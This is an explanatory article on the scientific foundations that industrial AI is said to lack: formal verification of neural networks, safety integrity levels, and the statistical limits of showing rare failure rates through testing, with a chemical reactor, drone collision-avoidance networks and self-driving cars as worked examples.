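# Scientific and technical foundations for industrial AI, and how long they may take to build

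## What industrial AI means and which foundations are said to be missing

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence that operates, controls or advises on physical production, energy, transport and similar systems. Examples include software that forecasts when a cutting tool will wear out, sets the coolant flow in a chemical plant or drives a lorry. Most recent examples contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Mistakes in these systems can injure people or destroy equipment, so many engineers and computer scientists hold that industrial AI needs scientific foundations it does not yet have, in verification, systems engineering and learning theory. Others expect useful systems to arrive first and the explanations later. How long the foundations might take depends on what they are for, and people use the term "industrial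 AI" for two rather different things.

In factories, industrial AI usually means data analysis. Jay Lee, a mechanical engineer, popularised this sense. *Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, Singh and Azamfar, 2019) describes "a systematic discipline" for developing, validating and deploying machine learning in industry so that the results last. Its main application is predicting equipment failure, followed by demand forecasting, quality control and robotics. It lists practical obstacles: data in incompatible formats, too few proven successes to convince managers, and a shortage of recorded breakdowns, since hardly any firms let their machines run until they fail.

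*Recent Advances and Prospects in Industrial AI and Applications* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of industrial AI. In one design, sensors record the vibration of cutting machines, software estimates each tool's remaining life by comparing it with similar tools, and an operator decides whether to change it. On one casing line at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, a tool-life system cut unplanned stoppages by 60 percent and defects from 6 to 3 per thousand. These figures are preliminary and come from a team that includes Foxconn staff. A wrong forecast in this setting spoils a part or, at worst, damages a machine.

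Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner who founded the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, means something more ambitious by industrial AI. His China Daily essay *Toward industrial artificial intelligence* (Sifakis, 2025) describes autonomous transport, smart grids, and factories and farms that run themselves. He contrasts these with assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions but leave someone else to act. An autonomous system pursues goals in a changing environment with little or no human intervention. Sifakis had been calling for a theory of such systems for some years, notably in *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019).

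The two senses overlap. Lee and his co-authors also want machines that slow themselves down when they detect a fault, and Sifakis also wants software that only analyses data streams. For safety, it is more useful to distinguish advisory uses, where a person checks the output before anything happens, from control uses, where the output goes straight to a valve, a brake or a circuit breaker. Official definitions tend to cover both. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and counterparts in six other countries on AI in the computers that run physical equipment. Its definition of AI includes predictions, recommendations and decisions.

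The call for new foundations mainly concerns control uses, though a human check on AI recommendations is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to act correctly about one time in ten when action is needed, and one time in a hundred at best. Those figures are for people who have instructions and usually an alarm. Someone who has to notice that a normally reliable recommendation is wrong has less information to act on.

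### The basic terms, in a chemical reactor

Suppose a tank holds a reaction that gives off heat. If it gives off heat faster than the cooling jacket removes it, the reaction speeds up, releases still more heat, and runs away. A controller trained on two years of plant records reads the temperature, pressure and feed rate every second and sets the coolant valve.

The **specification** is the exact statement of what the controller must and must not do, such as keeping the tank below 180°C at all times and the product within its purity limits. **Verification** means showing that the controller meets the specification, by proof where possible. An engineer might try to prove that no combination of sensor readings in the permitted range leads to a valve setting that lets the temperature past 180°C. Any such proof relies on a mathematical model of the tank. **Validation** means checking whether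 the specification and the system are right for the real use. A controller can pass verification and still fail validation, for example if 180°C is too high for this mixture or if the model ignores the scale that builds up inside the cooling jacket.

The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which the controller may run. For example, it may be limited to a coolant supply between 5 and 25°C, one approved catalyst, and steady production, with people handling start-up and shutdown. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the training data and the data the controller receives in use. It can happen when a heatwave warms the coolant or the purchasing department switches to a cheaper catalyst. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine, line or factory often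 do poorly on another.

The reactor also shows why the shortage of recorded breakdowns matters much more for control than for maintenance. Two years of good operation contain no runaways, so the controller has learned nothing directly about the event the specification is meant to prevent.

### How rarely a dangerous system may fail

Safety engineers express the required dependability as a failure rate, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, they assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Unlike functions that work continuously, those that act only in an emergency are rated by their probability of failing when needed.

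| Level | Continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in | Occasional use: chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

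Civil aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation, which the International Federation of Airworthiness traces to accident statistics. Aircraft systems had caused about one accident in ten, or four per 10 million flight hours. Regulators set a target of less than one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) for all systems together. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, and divided by 100. The 10⁻⁹ figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft.

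The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines a failure as "extremely improbable" if it is not expected to occur in the total operational life of all airplanes of its type. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour fits that definition. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, a failure at that rate has about a 6 percent chance of ever happening to any of them. US rules also require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies this requirement even to structural parts within aircraft systems. A learned component that could cause a catastrophe on its own would conflict with that requirement, however low its failure rate.

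In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls for failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour in the safety-critical tasks of autonomous systems, which is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. He considers this impossible to achieve with AI components at present.

Whether the target applies to the component or to the whole system matters a good deal. Chemical plants have separate trip systems, which detect a dangerous reading and shut the feed valve or start emergency cooling, whatever the controller is doing. For an ordinary controller without a safety role, HSE allows a claim of no better than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. If the plant also has a trip system that fails once in 1,000 demands and shares nothing with the controller, the combined rate is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

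On paper, the reactor meets Sifakis's target with a learned controller of modest quality. Somebody still has to show that the controller reaches 10⁻⁵, including when the catalyst changes, because a controller that errs more often triggers the trip more often. The scheme also works only because a reactor has a safe state that a simple device can recognise and bring about. A lorry in the middle lane of a motorway has no equivalent of shutting the feed valve, and the device that would have to recognise danger is itself a learned component that processes camera images.

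The best-known statement of the gap comes from computer vision. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of US experts compared the 97.0 percent accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ required for safety-critical systems. They concluded that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

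The comparison mixes units, because the 97 percent is accuracy per image, while IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation. A camera that classifies 10 frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 97 percent accuracy it gets 1,080 of them wrong. If every error were dangerous, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow one error in 36 trillion decisions. On the same assumption, a camera with an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would make a dangerous error about once in three years of continuous running, which is too often even for SIL 1.

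Other considerations shrink the gap. Most wrong labels harm nobody, and a vehicle sees the same pedestrian in dozens of successive frames, so it has many chances to correct a miss, though it may repeat the miss because frames a tenth of a second apart look nearly the same. Not every safety function needs a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, which according to HSE is the lowest anyone may claim for a system in continuous use. The National Academies committee itself gives traffic lights as an example of SIL 1.

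Benchmark accuracy therefore cannot be converted into a failure rate without knowing which errors are dangerous and how they cluster. But even if only one error in a million were dangerous, the camera would still fail about once in a thousand hours, five orders of magnitude short of Sifakis's target. The committee's conclusion holds even though its arithmetic is imprecise.

### What the critics say is missing

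Sifakis makes the broadest version of the claim, arguing that AI today supplies building blocks for intelligent systems but no engineering principles for putting them together reliably. Engineers can describe a traditional system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and use that description to prove that certain defects are absent. They can only test a neural network, and testing can reveal defects but can't prove that there are none.

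Sifakis also describes a gap in testing. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the system's possible behaviour that their tests have exercised, by counting the lines of code or logical branches that ran, but he sees no counterpart for a neural network. Car makers instead quote millions of simulated miles, a figure he considers technically worthless until they show how simulated miles correspond to real ones.

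Engineers also can't safely assume that a system that handles the hardest case will handle easier ones, though they often test on that basis. In simulations, driving software that gets through a complex intersection may fail in a simpler scene. If this holds generally, it is his most damaging point, because it means that a successful test is weak evidence of how a system will perform even in similar situations.

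How far this applies depends on the kind of industrial AI. Sifakis distinguishes systems with numerical inputs and outputs, where a formula can state which outputs are correct, from language models, whose answers people must interpret. The reactor controller is a numerical system, so at least its specification can be exact.

Sifakis proposes combining machine learning with symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) within an extended form of systems engineering, built around his own agent architecture. He accepts that assurance will stay below what engineers achieve for traditional critical systems. In his essay *AI* (2026), he writes that rigorous testing and simulation will have to replace model-based proofs, and that monitoring during operation must make up for the missing guarantees.

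The National Academies committee reached a similar conclusion from the perspective of practising safety engineers. It considered only physical harm, in systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and used evidence up to the end of 2024. The finding it ranks as most important is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, which they must reconcile. Another is that safe integration of machine learning into physical systems "requires a new engineering discipline" drawing on both machine learning and systems engineering. Machine learning researchers judge a component in isolation by its benchmark performance, whereas safety engineers start from a list of hazards and a written specification, and expect to trace every part of the design back to that specification.

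A learned component breaks that chain, because its specification is in effect a set of training examples. The committee also found that current components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, which are the focus of safety engineering. The committee is less absolute than Sifakis on proof, and lists neural network verification as a field that has made progress and needs to scale.

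Between them, the critics want three things for the reactor. Verification would prove that no permitted reading leads the controller to let the tank overheat. Systems engineering would provide a method for building a dependable system from parts that sometimes err, including how to divide the work between controller, trip and operator. It would also provide a way to present the result as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Learning theory would set a limit in advance on how often the controller will be wrong on data it has never seen, and show how much that limit loosens when the catalyst changes. Some guarantees about error rates already exist, but the National Academies committee points out that they rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

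The opposing view is that engineers should build first and explain later. Its defenders can point out that the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than any airline would today, and that demanding near-perfect safety at the outset can stop a technology before anyone learns how to make it safe. They can add that systems used under limits and supervision produce the data on rare events that theorists lack. Sifakis rejects this argument where trust is essential, and calls the idea that AI is "good enough" for certain applications "a dangerous lure".

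## Mathematical results: what can be proved about a trained network

Computer scientists can already prove some of what the critics ask for, provided the network is small and its inputs are numbers rather than pictures. Their methods extend those engineers use on ordinary critical software.

There, engineers work from a model made of states and transition rules. The trip system that backs up the reactor controller might have three states (armed, tripped and resetting) and a few rules, such as moving from armed to tripped when the temperature passes 175°C. The specification is a formula about those states, for example that the feed valve is never open in the tripped state. A program called a model checker then tests the formula in every state the rules can reach. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led to it. When a model has too many states to visit, engineers write a mathematical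 proof and have a computer check it.

Sifakis, who helped invent model checking, describes its limits in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (2018). Model checking requires a single model of the whole system and a formal description of its environment. Engineers had trouble supplying both long before systems included neural networks.

A trained network is an exact mathematical object, although it has no list of states. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and passes every result through an activation function, usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The whole network is therefore a function f, and the verification problem is to show that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a safe set Y. For the reactor, X might be all permitted readings with the temperature above 170°C,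 and Y all settings that open the coolant valve at least 80 percent.

### Why exact answers cost so much

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the specification is y ≤ 3. It is true, but there are infinitely many inputs, so no number of tests proves it.

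The method that needs the least computation, interval arithmetic, passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, h₁ lies between 0 and 2. h₂ has the same range, so the method can show only that y is at most 4, and the proof fails. No input produces 4, because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that both neurons depend on x₂.

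Bound propagation, in its more refined forms, keeps that fact by carrying formulas through the network. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Putting the line in place of each neuron gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel and the specification holds. But the straight line is still an approximation, so this method could not prove y ≤ 2.5, which is also true.

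A ReLU neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. To give an exact answer, the verifier has to consider these two modes separately for each neuron. Once the modes are fixed, the network is a linear formula.

| h₁ | h₂ | y equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

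So y never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 whenever x₁ = 1. Two neurons gave four cases, and n neurons can give 2ⁿ, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Practical tools therefore propagate bounds first and split a neuron into its two modes only where the bounds are too loose.

Verification researchers call a method sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Case splitting is both. Interval arithmetic and straight-line bounds are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to prove a network safe, the engineer doesn't know whether the network is unsafe or the bounds are too loose. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) classifies existing tools this way and finds that the incomplete ones scale better but raise false alarms. For a safety case, that is usually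 a good trade, because a false alarm leads to some retraining or a narrower operating range, while an unsound tool could miss the one reading at which the network overheats the tank.

Probably no method can avoid this explosion for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed violation quickly by running that input through the network, but finding one is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

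The second part encodes a puzzle called 3-SAT in a network. The player sets each variable to true (1) or false (0) so that every condition on a list holds, and each condition has the form "a or b or c". One ReLU neuron can test such a condition, because 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so its output can reach the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Extra neurons stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

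The original NP-completeness proof had flaws in both parts. Sälzer and Lange repaired them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and showed that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU neurons. The problem remains hard even for small networks whose weights and constants take only three values. Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find a practically useful class of networks for which exact verification is always fast.

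*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) distinguishes finding a violation, which is NP-complete, from proving that none exists, which is coNP-complete. This matters for certification because an assessor can confirm a counterexample in a fraction of a second, but there may be no short proof of safety to check. Recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in and so can handle sequences of any length, are even harder to verify. Some questions about them are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

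### What verifiers have managed in practice

NP-completeness describes the worst case, but engineers only need an answer for their particular network. Katz and colleagues tried their tool, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons and took five numerical inputs describing the drone and a nearby aircraft. It scored five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

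Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons and could handle the rest without splitting. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The proof for one of these situations took about 11 minutes per network on average. Other properties were much harder to check. One took 50 hours and half a million case splits for a single network, and the tool ran out of time on another. Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave advice that contradicted its design, and the team planned to retrain that network.

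Perhaps the most instructive result concerned the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is distant and slow. This looked obviously desirable, but Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The team then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, since the networks have a built-in preference for repeating their previous advice. In the terms used for the reactor, verification showed that the networks violated the specification, but only validation could show that the specification was wrong.

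Proof time depended as much on the size of the input set as on the size of the network. For one chosen input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that disturbances of up to 0.01 never change the network's advice, and about four hours for disturbances of up to 0.1. The tool also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. An aviation authority would have reason to ask for proofs that an independent program could check, but the tool's makers left those for later work.

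Dolcetti and colleagues report that the networks in the field's annual competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, against hundreds of billions in large language models. The National Academies committee found that verification methods are orders of magnitude behind current perception models. Researchers mostly test these methods on collections of tiny images, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of successive splits. Even some small networks are hard to verify if their training did little to constrain their weights.

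Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They argue that existing tools can handle networks of the sizes engineers use for control and some perception tasks. The two assessments are easier to reconcile than they look, because network size depends on the task. A controller that reads temperature, pressure and feed rate can be very small, perhaps smaller than the drone networks of 2017, so its size is unlikely to prevent verification. Size is more likely to be an obstacle for a network that interprets a motorway scene.

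### No formula for a pedestrian

Network size is an easier problem than specifying what to prove. Even with a verifier that could handle any network instantly, somebody would still have to write down the property to be proved, and no formula picks out the images that contain a pedestrian or the vibration signals that come from a worn bearing. Bollig observes that if people could write down what makes a picture a dog or a cat, they probably wouldn't need the network.

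The drone networks avoided this difficulty because the right answers existed before training began. Their designers had first worked out the right advisories by other means and stored them in a large lookup table, and the networks were a compressed copy of it. Many control problems are like this, at least in part, because physics determines what is dangerous. For example, a tank above 180°C is too hot whatever the controller has learned.

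For perception, researchers mostly prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take a known image x₀ that a person has labelled, choose a small number ε, and show that the network gives the same label to x₀ and to every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of it. Such a proof is useful against tampering and sensor noise but covers very little else. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, and the number of possible photographs of that size has more than four million digits. A thousand robustness proofs cover only a thousand small neighbourhoods in that space. If the network mislabels x₀, the proof shows only that it gives nearby images the same wrong label.

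The conditions that worry safety engineers mostly lie outside those neighbourhoods. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, and a healthy bearing from a new supplier may vibrate quite differently from the old one. The National Academies committee makes the same point about weather. It suggests training a generative model to learn how fog changes an image, then verifying the network against everything that model can produce. This would be a real advance on pixel noise, but the proof would hold only for the fog the model generates, and somebody would have to show that it resembles real fog.

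Researchers working on verified AI have split the problem into five challenges: describing the environment, writing the specification, representing the learned component in a form that tools can analyse, building faster reasoning engines, and designing systems that are correct from the start. For the specification problem, they suggest starting with the whole system. Nobody can formally define a pedestrian, but an engineer can state that an emergency braking system must keep a minimum distance from any object, and then derive what the camera network must do to make that possible. A requirement to detect any solid object in the vehicle's path within 60 metres is much closer to being measurable than a requirement to recognise people.

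Describing the environment may be the hardest of the five for vehicles. If the model lets other drivers do anything, the verifier will always find a crash, because some driver could swerve into the car at the last moment. If the model restricts them to reasonable behaviour, the proof covers only reasonable drivers. Assigning probabilities to their behaviour helps, but then the proof depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

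This is why the National Academies committee, in its list of research gaps, asks for new approaches to verification as well as larger-scale versions of existing ones. More computing power and AI systems that write machine-checked proofs should shorten the search for a proof, but they help much less when a team cannot yet say what it wants to prove.

### Whether anyone can verify a whole autonomous system

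A proof about the reactor controller alone shows only that it opens the valve when it should. To show that the tank stays below 180°C, a verifier must run the network and a model of the tank together in a loop. It starts with all the states the tank might be in, say any temperature from 150 to 155°C. It uses that range to calculate every valve setting the controller could produce, then applies the equations of the tank to get the possible temperatures one second later, and repeats. If the range never reaches 180°C, the tank stays below the limit for the period the calculation covers. Each round adds a little approximation error, so the range tends to grow and may eventually include temperatures that the real tank could never reach.

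Zheng and colleagues cite a case in which researchers verified an emergency braking controller this way, together with a model of the vehicle. The controller had been trained by trial and error. So proofs exist for learned components that act on the physical world, in systems that can be described by a few numbers and well-understood equations.

Sifakis doubts that this extends much further, and considers formal validation impossible for autonomous systems made up of many agents. One of his reasons, which he gave at a conference in Shanghai in October 2025, is that model checking needs a mathematical model of the system and engineers cannot extract one from a neural network (Wu, *Turing Award Laureate*, 2025). He had already written in 2018 that machine learning techniques cannot be verified.

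Sifakis's claim is too strong if taken literally. Reluplex had already proved properties of 300-neuron networks in 2017, and a network's weights are a complete model of the network. Engineers lack a model of how the pixels relate to the street. Sifakis has a strong case if the claim is only that networks working on images or language have no formal account of the right answer. The drone networks that Reluplex verified are numerical systems by his own distinction, so this narrower claim doesn't cover them.

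His argument that safe agents can form an unsafe group does not depend on neural networks. If four cars reach a crossroads together and each correctly gives way to the car on its right, none of them ever moves, though no single car is at fault. The number of possible combinations becomes enormous when vehicles join and leave or form temporary convoys.

*Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which Sifakis co-wrote, gives a partial answer using assume-guarantee contracts. Such a contract states that a component will behave in a certain way if its surroundings behave in a certain way. The paper proves that when every vehicle keeps its contract, a safe situation on the road always leads to another safe one, so traffic that starts safe stays safe. Each vehicle needs only what it can see locally, and designers have to deal with a limited number of types of situation,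 such as a merge or a crossing, rather than every possible traffic pattern. But the method takes the vehicles' positions and speeds as given, and ensuring that a camera measures them correctly is a separate, harder problem.

*ScenicProver* (2025) uses contracts to combine proofs with tests. Its example is a car that must not hit the vehicle ahead. Testing the complete car in simulation gives a probability that it behaves correctly, but every design change invalidates the earlier tests, and this approach makes no use of the sensor makers' guarantees. With a contract for each component, engineers can prove some contracts and use their limited number of tests on the others. The result for the whole car is still probabilistic, but it is stronger than the same number of whole-car tests would give.

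Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, go further in that direction. Bensalem works at Sifakis's laboratory, Verimag, and the paper shares much of his pessimism: it finds that existing methods cannot deliver provable guarantees for such systems, and that failures in trained networks are too easy to find for a perfect one to be likely. The authors respond by changing the guarantee. Instead of proving that a network is never wrong, they want to prove a limit on how often it is wrong in use:

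error = the sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × [1 if the network is wrong on x, 0 if it is right],

where P(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. This is the same quantity as the chance of failing when needed in IEC 61508.

The change avoids much of the specification problem. A proof for all inputs needs a formula for "pedestrian", but an estimate of the error rate needs only correct labels for the sampled images, which people can provide. However, the guarantee depends on P(x), which shifts with the weather and the catalyst. Training may also be unable to remove some error, because two people may label the same image differently. Under the paper's plan, engineers would first analyse the whole system to learn which component errors matter, then establish limits on those errors component by component. How to derive a numerical limit for the system from the limits on its components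 is still one of the paper's research questions, so this form of guarantee might be achievable but has not yet been achieved.

Zheng and colleagues (October 2026) consider systems containing foundation models (very large networks trained on general data and adapted to many tasks), which look the hardest to verify. They accept that proving such a model correct is the wrong goal, and argue that assurance "does not require complete verification of the foundation model itself". The model would fill in an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, positions, speeds and the uncertainty of each entry. Ordinary software with a verifiable specification would use that description to reason and plan. Engineers would verify the planner, the contracts between the parts and the translation steps. A runtime monitor would hand control to a simpler controller when an assumption fails.

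This is a sensible division of labour, and it makes complete verification of large networks look less urgent than Sifakis's account implies. It is still a research agenda, supported by individual tools and case studies, and no complete vehicle or plant has been verified this way. Its weak point is the scene description. If the foundation model leaves out a pedestrian, the planner will reason correctly from a wrong description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors inevitably pass into the description. They want components to report "unknown" when they are unsure, but this helps only if the model that missed the pedestrian also detects that something is wrong.

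## Statistical results: how much testing a rare failure requires

Engineers who cannot prove that a system is safe can run it and count its failures. This works well for light bulbs and pumps, but it takes far too long for failure rates as low as those in the SIL table.

Suppose dangerous failures arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ keeps the system running until a clean record would be a surprise from anything worse, meaning until e^(−λT) falls to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives λT = ln 20, or about 3, so

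T = 3/λ.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Failure-free hours | One machine | 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (HSE's limit for an ordinary controller) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁸ (Sifakis's target) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (one catastrophic aircraft failure condition) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

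These are minimum figures. A single failure during the run raises the requirement from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ. A system whose true failure rate is exactly λ will pass the test only one time in twenty, so a maker who wants a fair chance of passing has to build a system much better than the target. Even a system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has only a 74 percent chance of completing the run without a failure.

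For a device that acts only in an emergency, the same formula applies, with the number of demands in place of hours. To show that the reactor's trip system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, a team needs to run about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which a test rig could do in a few weeks.

### The same problem in ordinary software

The same problem applies to software other than AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA study, considers flight computers with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A computer with that failure rate runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. With 10,000 copies on test, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli estimated that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

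They also examined two ways round the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improving trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, reaching the target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority output. If each version runs once a second, fails once in a million executions and fails independently of the others, the combined system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If the failures aren't independent, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² an hour. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing cannot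 establish independence, because two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours will probably run for a century without failing together.

The reactor's 10⁻⁸ figure relied on the same assumption, which is reasonable for a simple trip but would be much harder to defend for two neural networks trained on similar pictures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what an observer should believe. Someone with no prior knowledge who has watched a program run for t hours without failure can give only even odds that it will run for another t hours. Anyone who tests for 1,000 hours and then claims a median of a million hours to the next failure essentially believed that figure before testing began. A good track record adds less than people expect. If a development method has succeeded on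 all ten previous projects, the estimated chance that the eleventh will succeed is 11/12.

They advised designing plants and vehicles so that nobody needs such a figure from software. They cite British nuclear guidance, under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that level takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4, but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate SIL 4 levels.

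Makers of ordinary critical software have coped with the limits of testing for decades because they have other grounds for confidence, such as simple designs, proofs and small changes to trusted products. Most of those grounds are weaker for a learned component, so confidence in it has to depend more on hours of testing, which can provide only limited evidence that failures are rare.

### Miles instead of hours

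*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula to cars. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that their fatality rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

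Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a human-level injury rate takes much less driving. Four million miles without an injury would be enough.

The death rate for human drivers is also an easier benchmark than Sifakis's target. At 25 miles an hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 27 times his target. Showing by mileage alone that a system meets the target would take 7.5 billion failure-free miles.

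Derek Jones, who studies software engineering data, called the 400 years "just silly". In a mailing-list exchange with Strigini (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025), he calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, and large fleets exist: *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the distance driven by Waymo's driverless taxis at 200 million miles by February 2026. But Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before selling to the public. Putting 100,000 cars on the road would already be a public release, and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated.

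Strigini's own caveat in that exchange was that the calculation holds only if the car and the way people use it stay the same.

### What an update does to the count

Systems rarely stay the same during testing. Suppose 1,000 machines run continuously and their maker updates the software every two months. Each version collects about 1.5 million hours, enough to show a failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That rate falls within SIL 1 and is 200 times Sifakis's target. Running the programme for more years does not improve the result, because the count restarts with each version.

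Whether test hours logged before a change still count depends on what changed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so the only direct evidence that a repair did no harm is a long run afterwards. Engineers can sometimes show that a patch to conventional software affects only one module, but they can seldom make that argument for a neural network because retraining usually alters weights throughout it.

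Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, observe that assessors often keep either all or none of the old evidence. They and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference as a middle course.

Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revise it as test results come in. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify the whole shape. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to defend only one or two statements about the prior. The method then uses whichever prior fits those statements and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

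Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to the RAND problem. Their assessor is 90 percent sure before any road test that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. He wants to become 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as they are. In the worst case the remaining 10 percent all falls on a car that only just misses the human standard, because that is the hardest bad car to tell from a good one. The odds on a good car are then 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. If p is the human fatality rate per mile and ε the design goal, n clean miles multiply the odds by e^((p − ε)n), so

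n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts only 10 percent sure needs 476 million miles, well above it.

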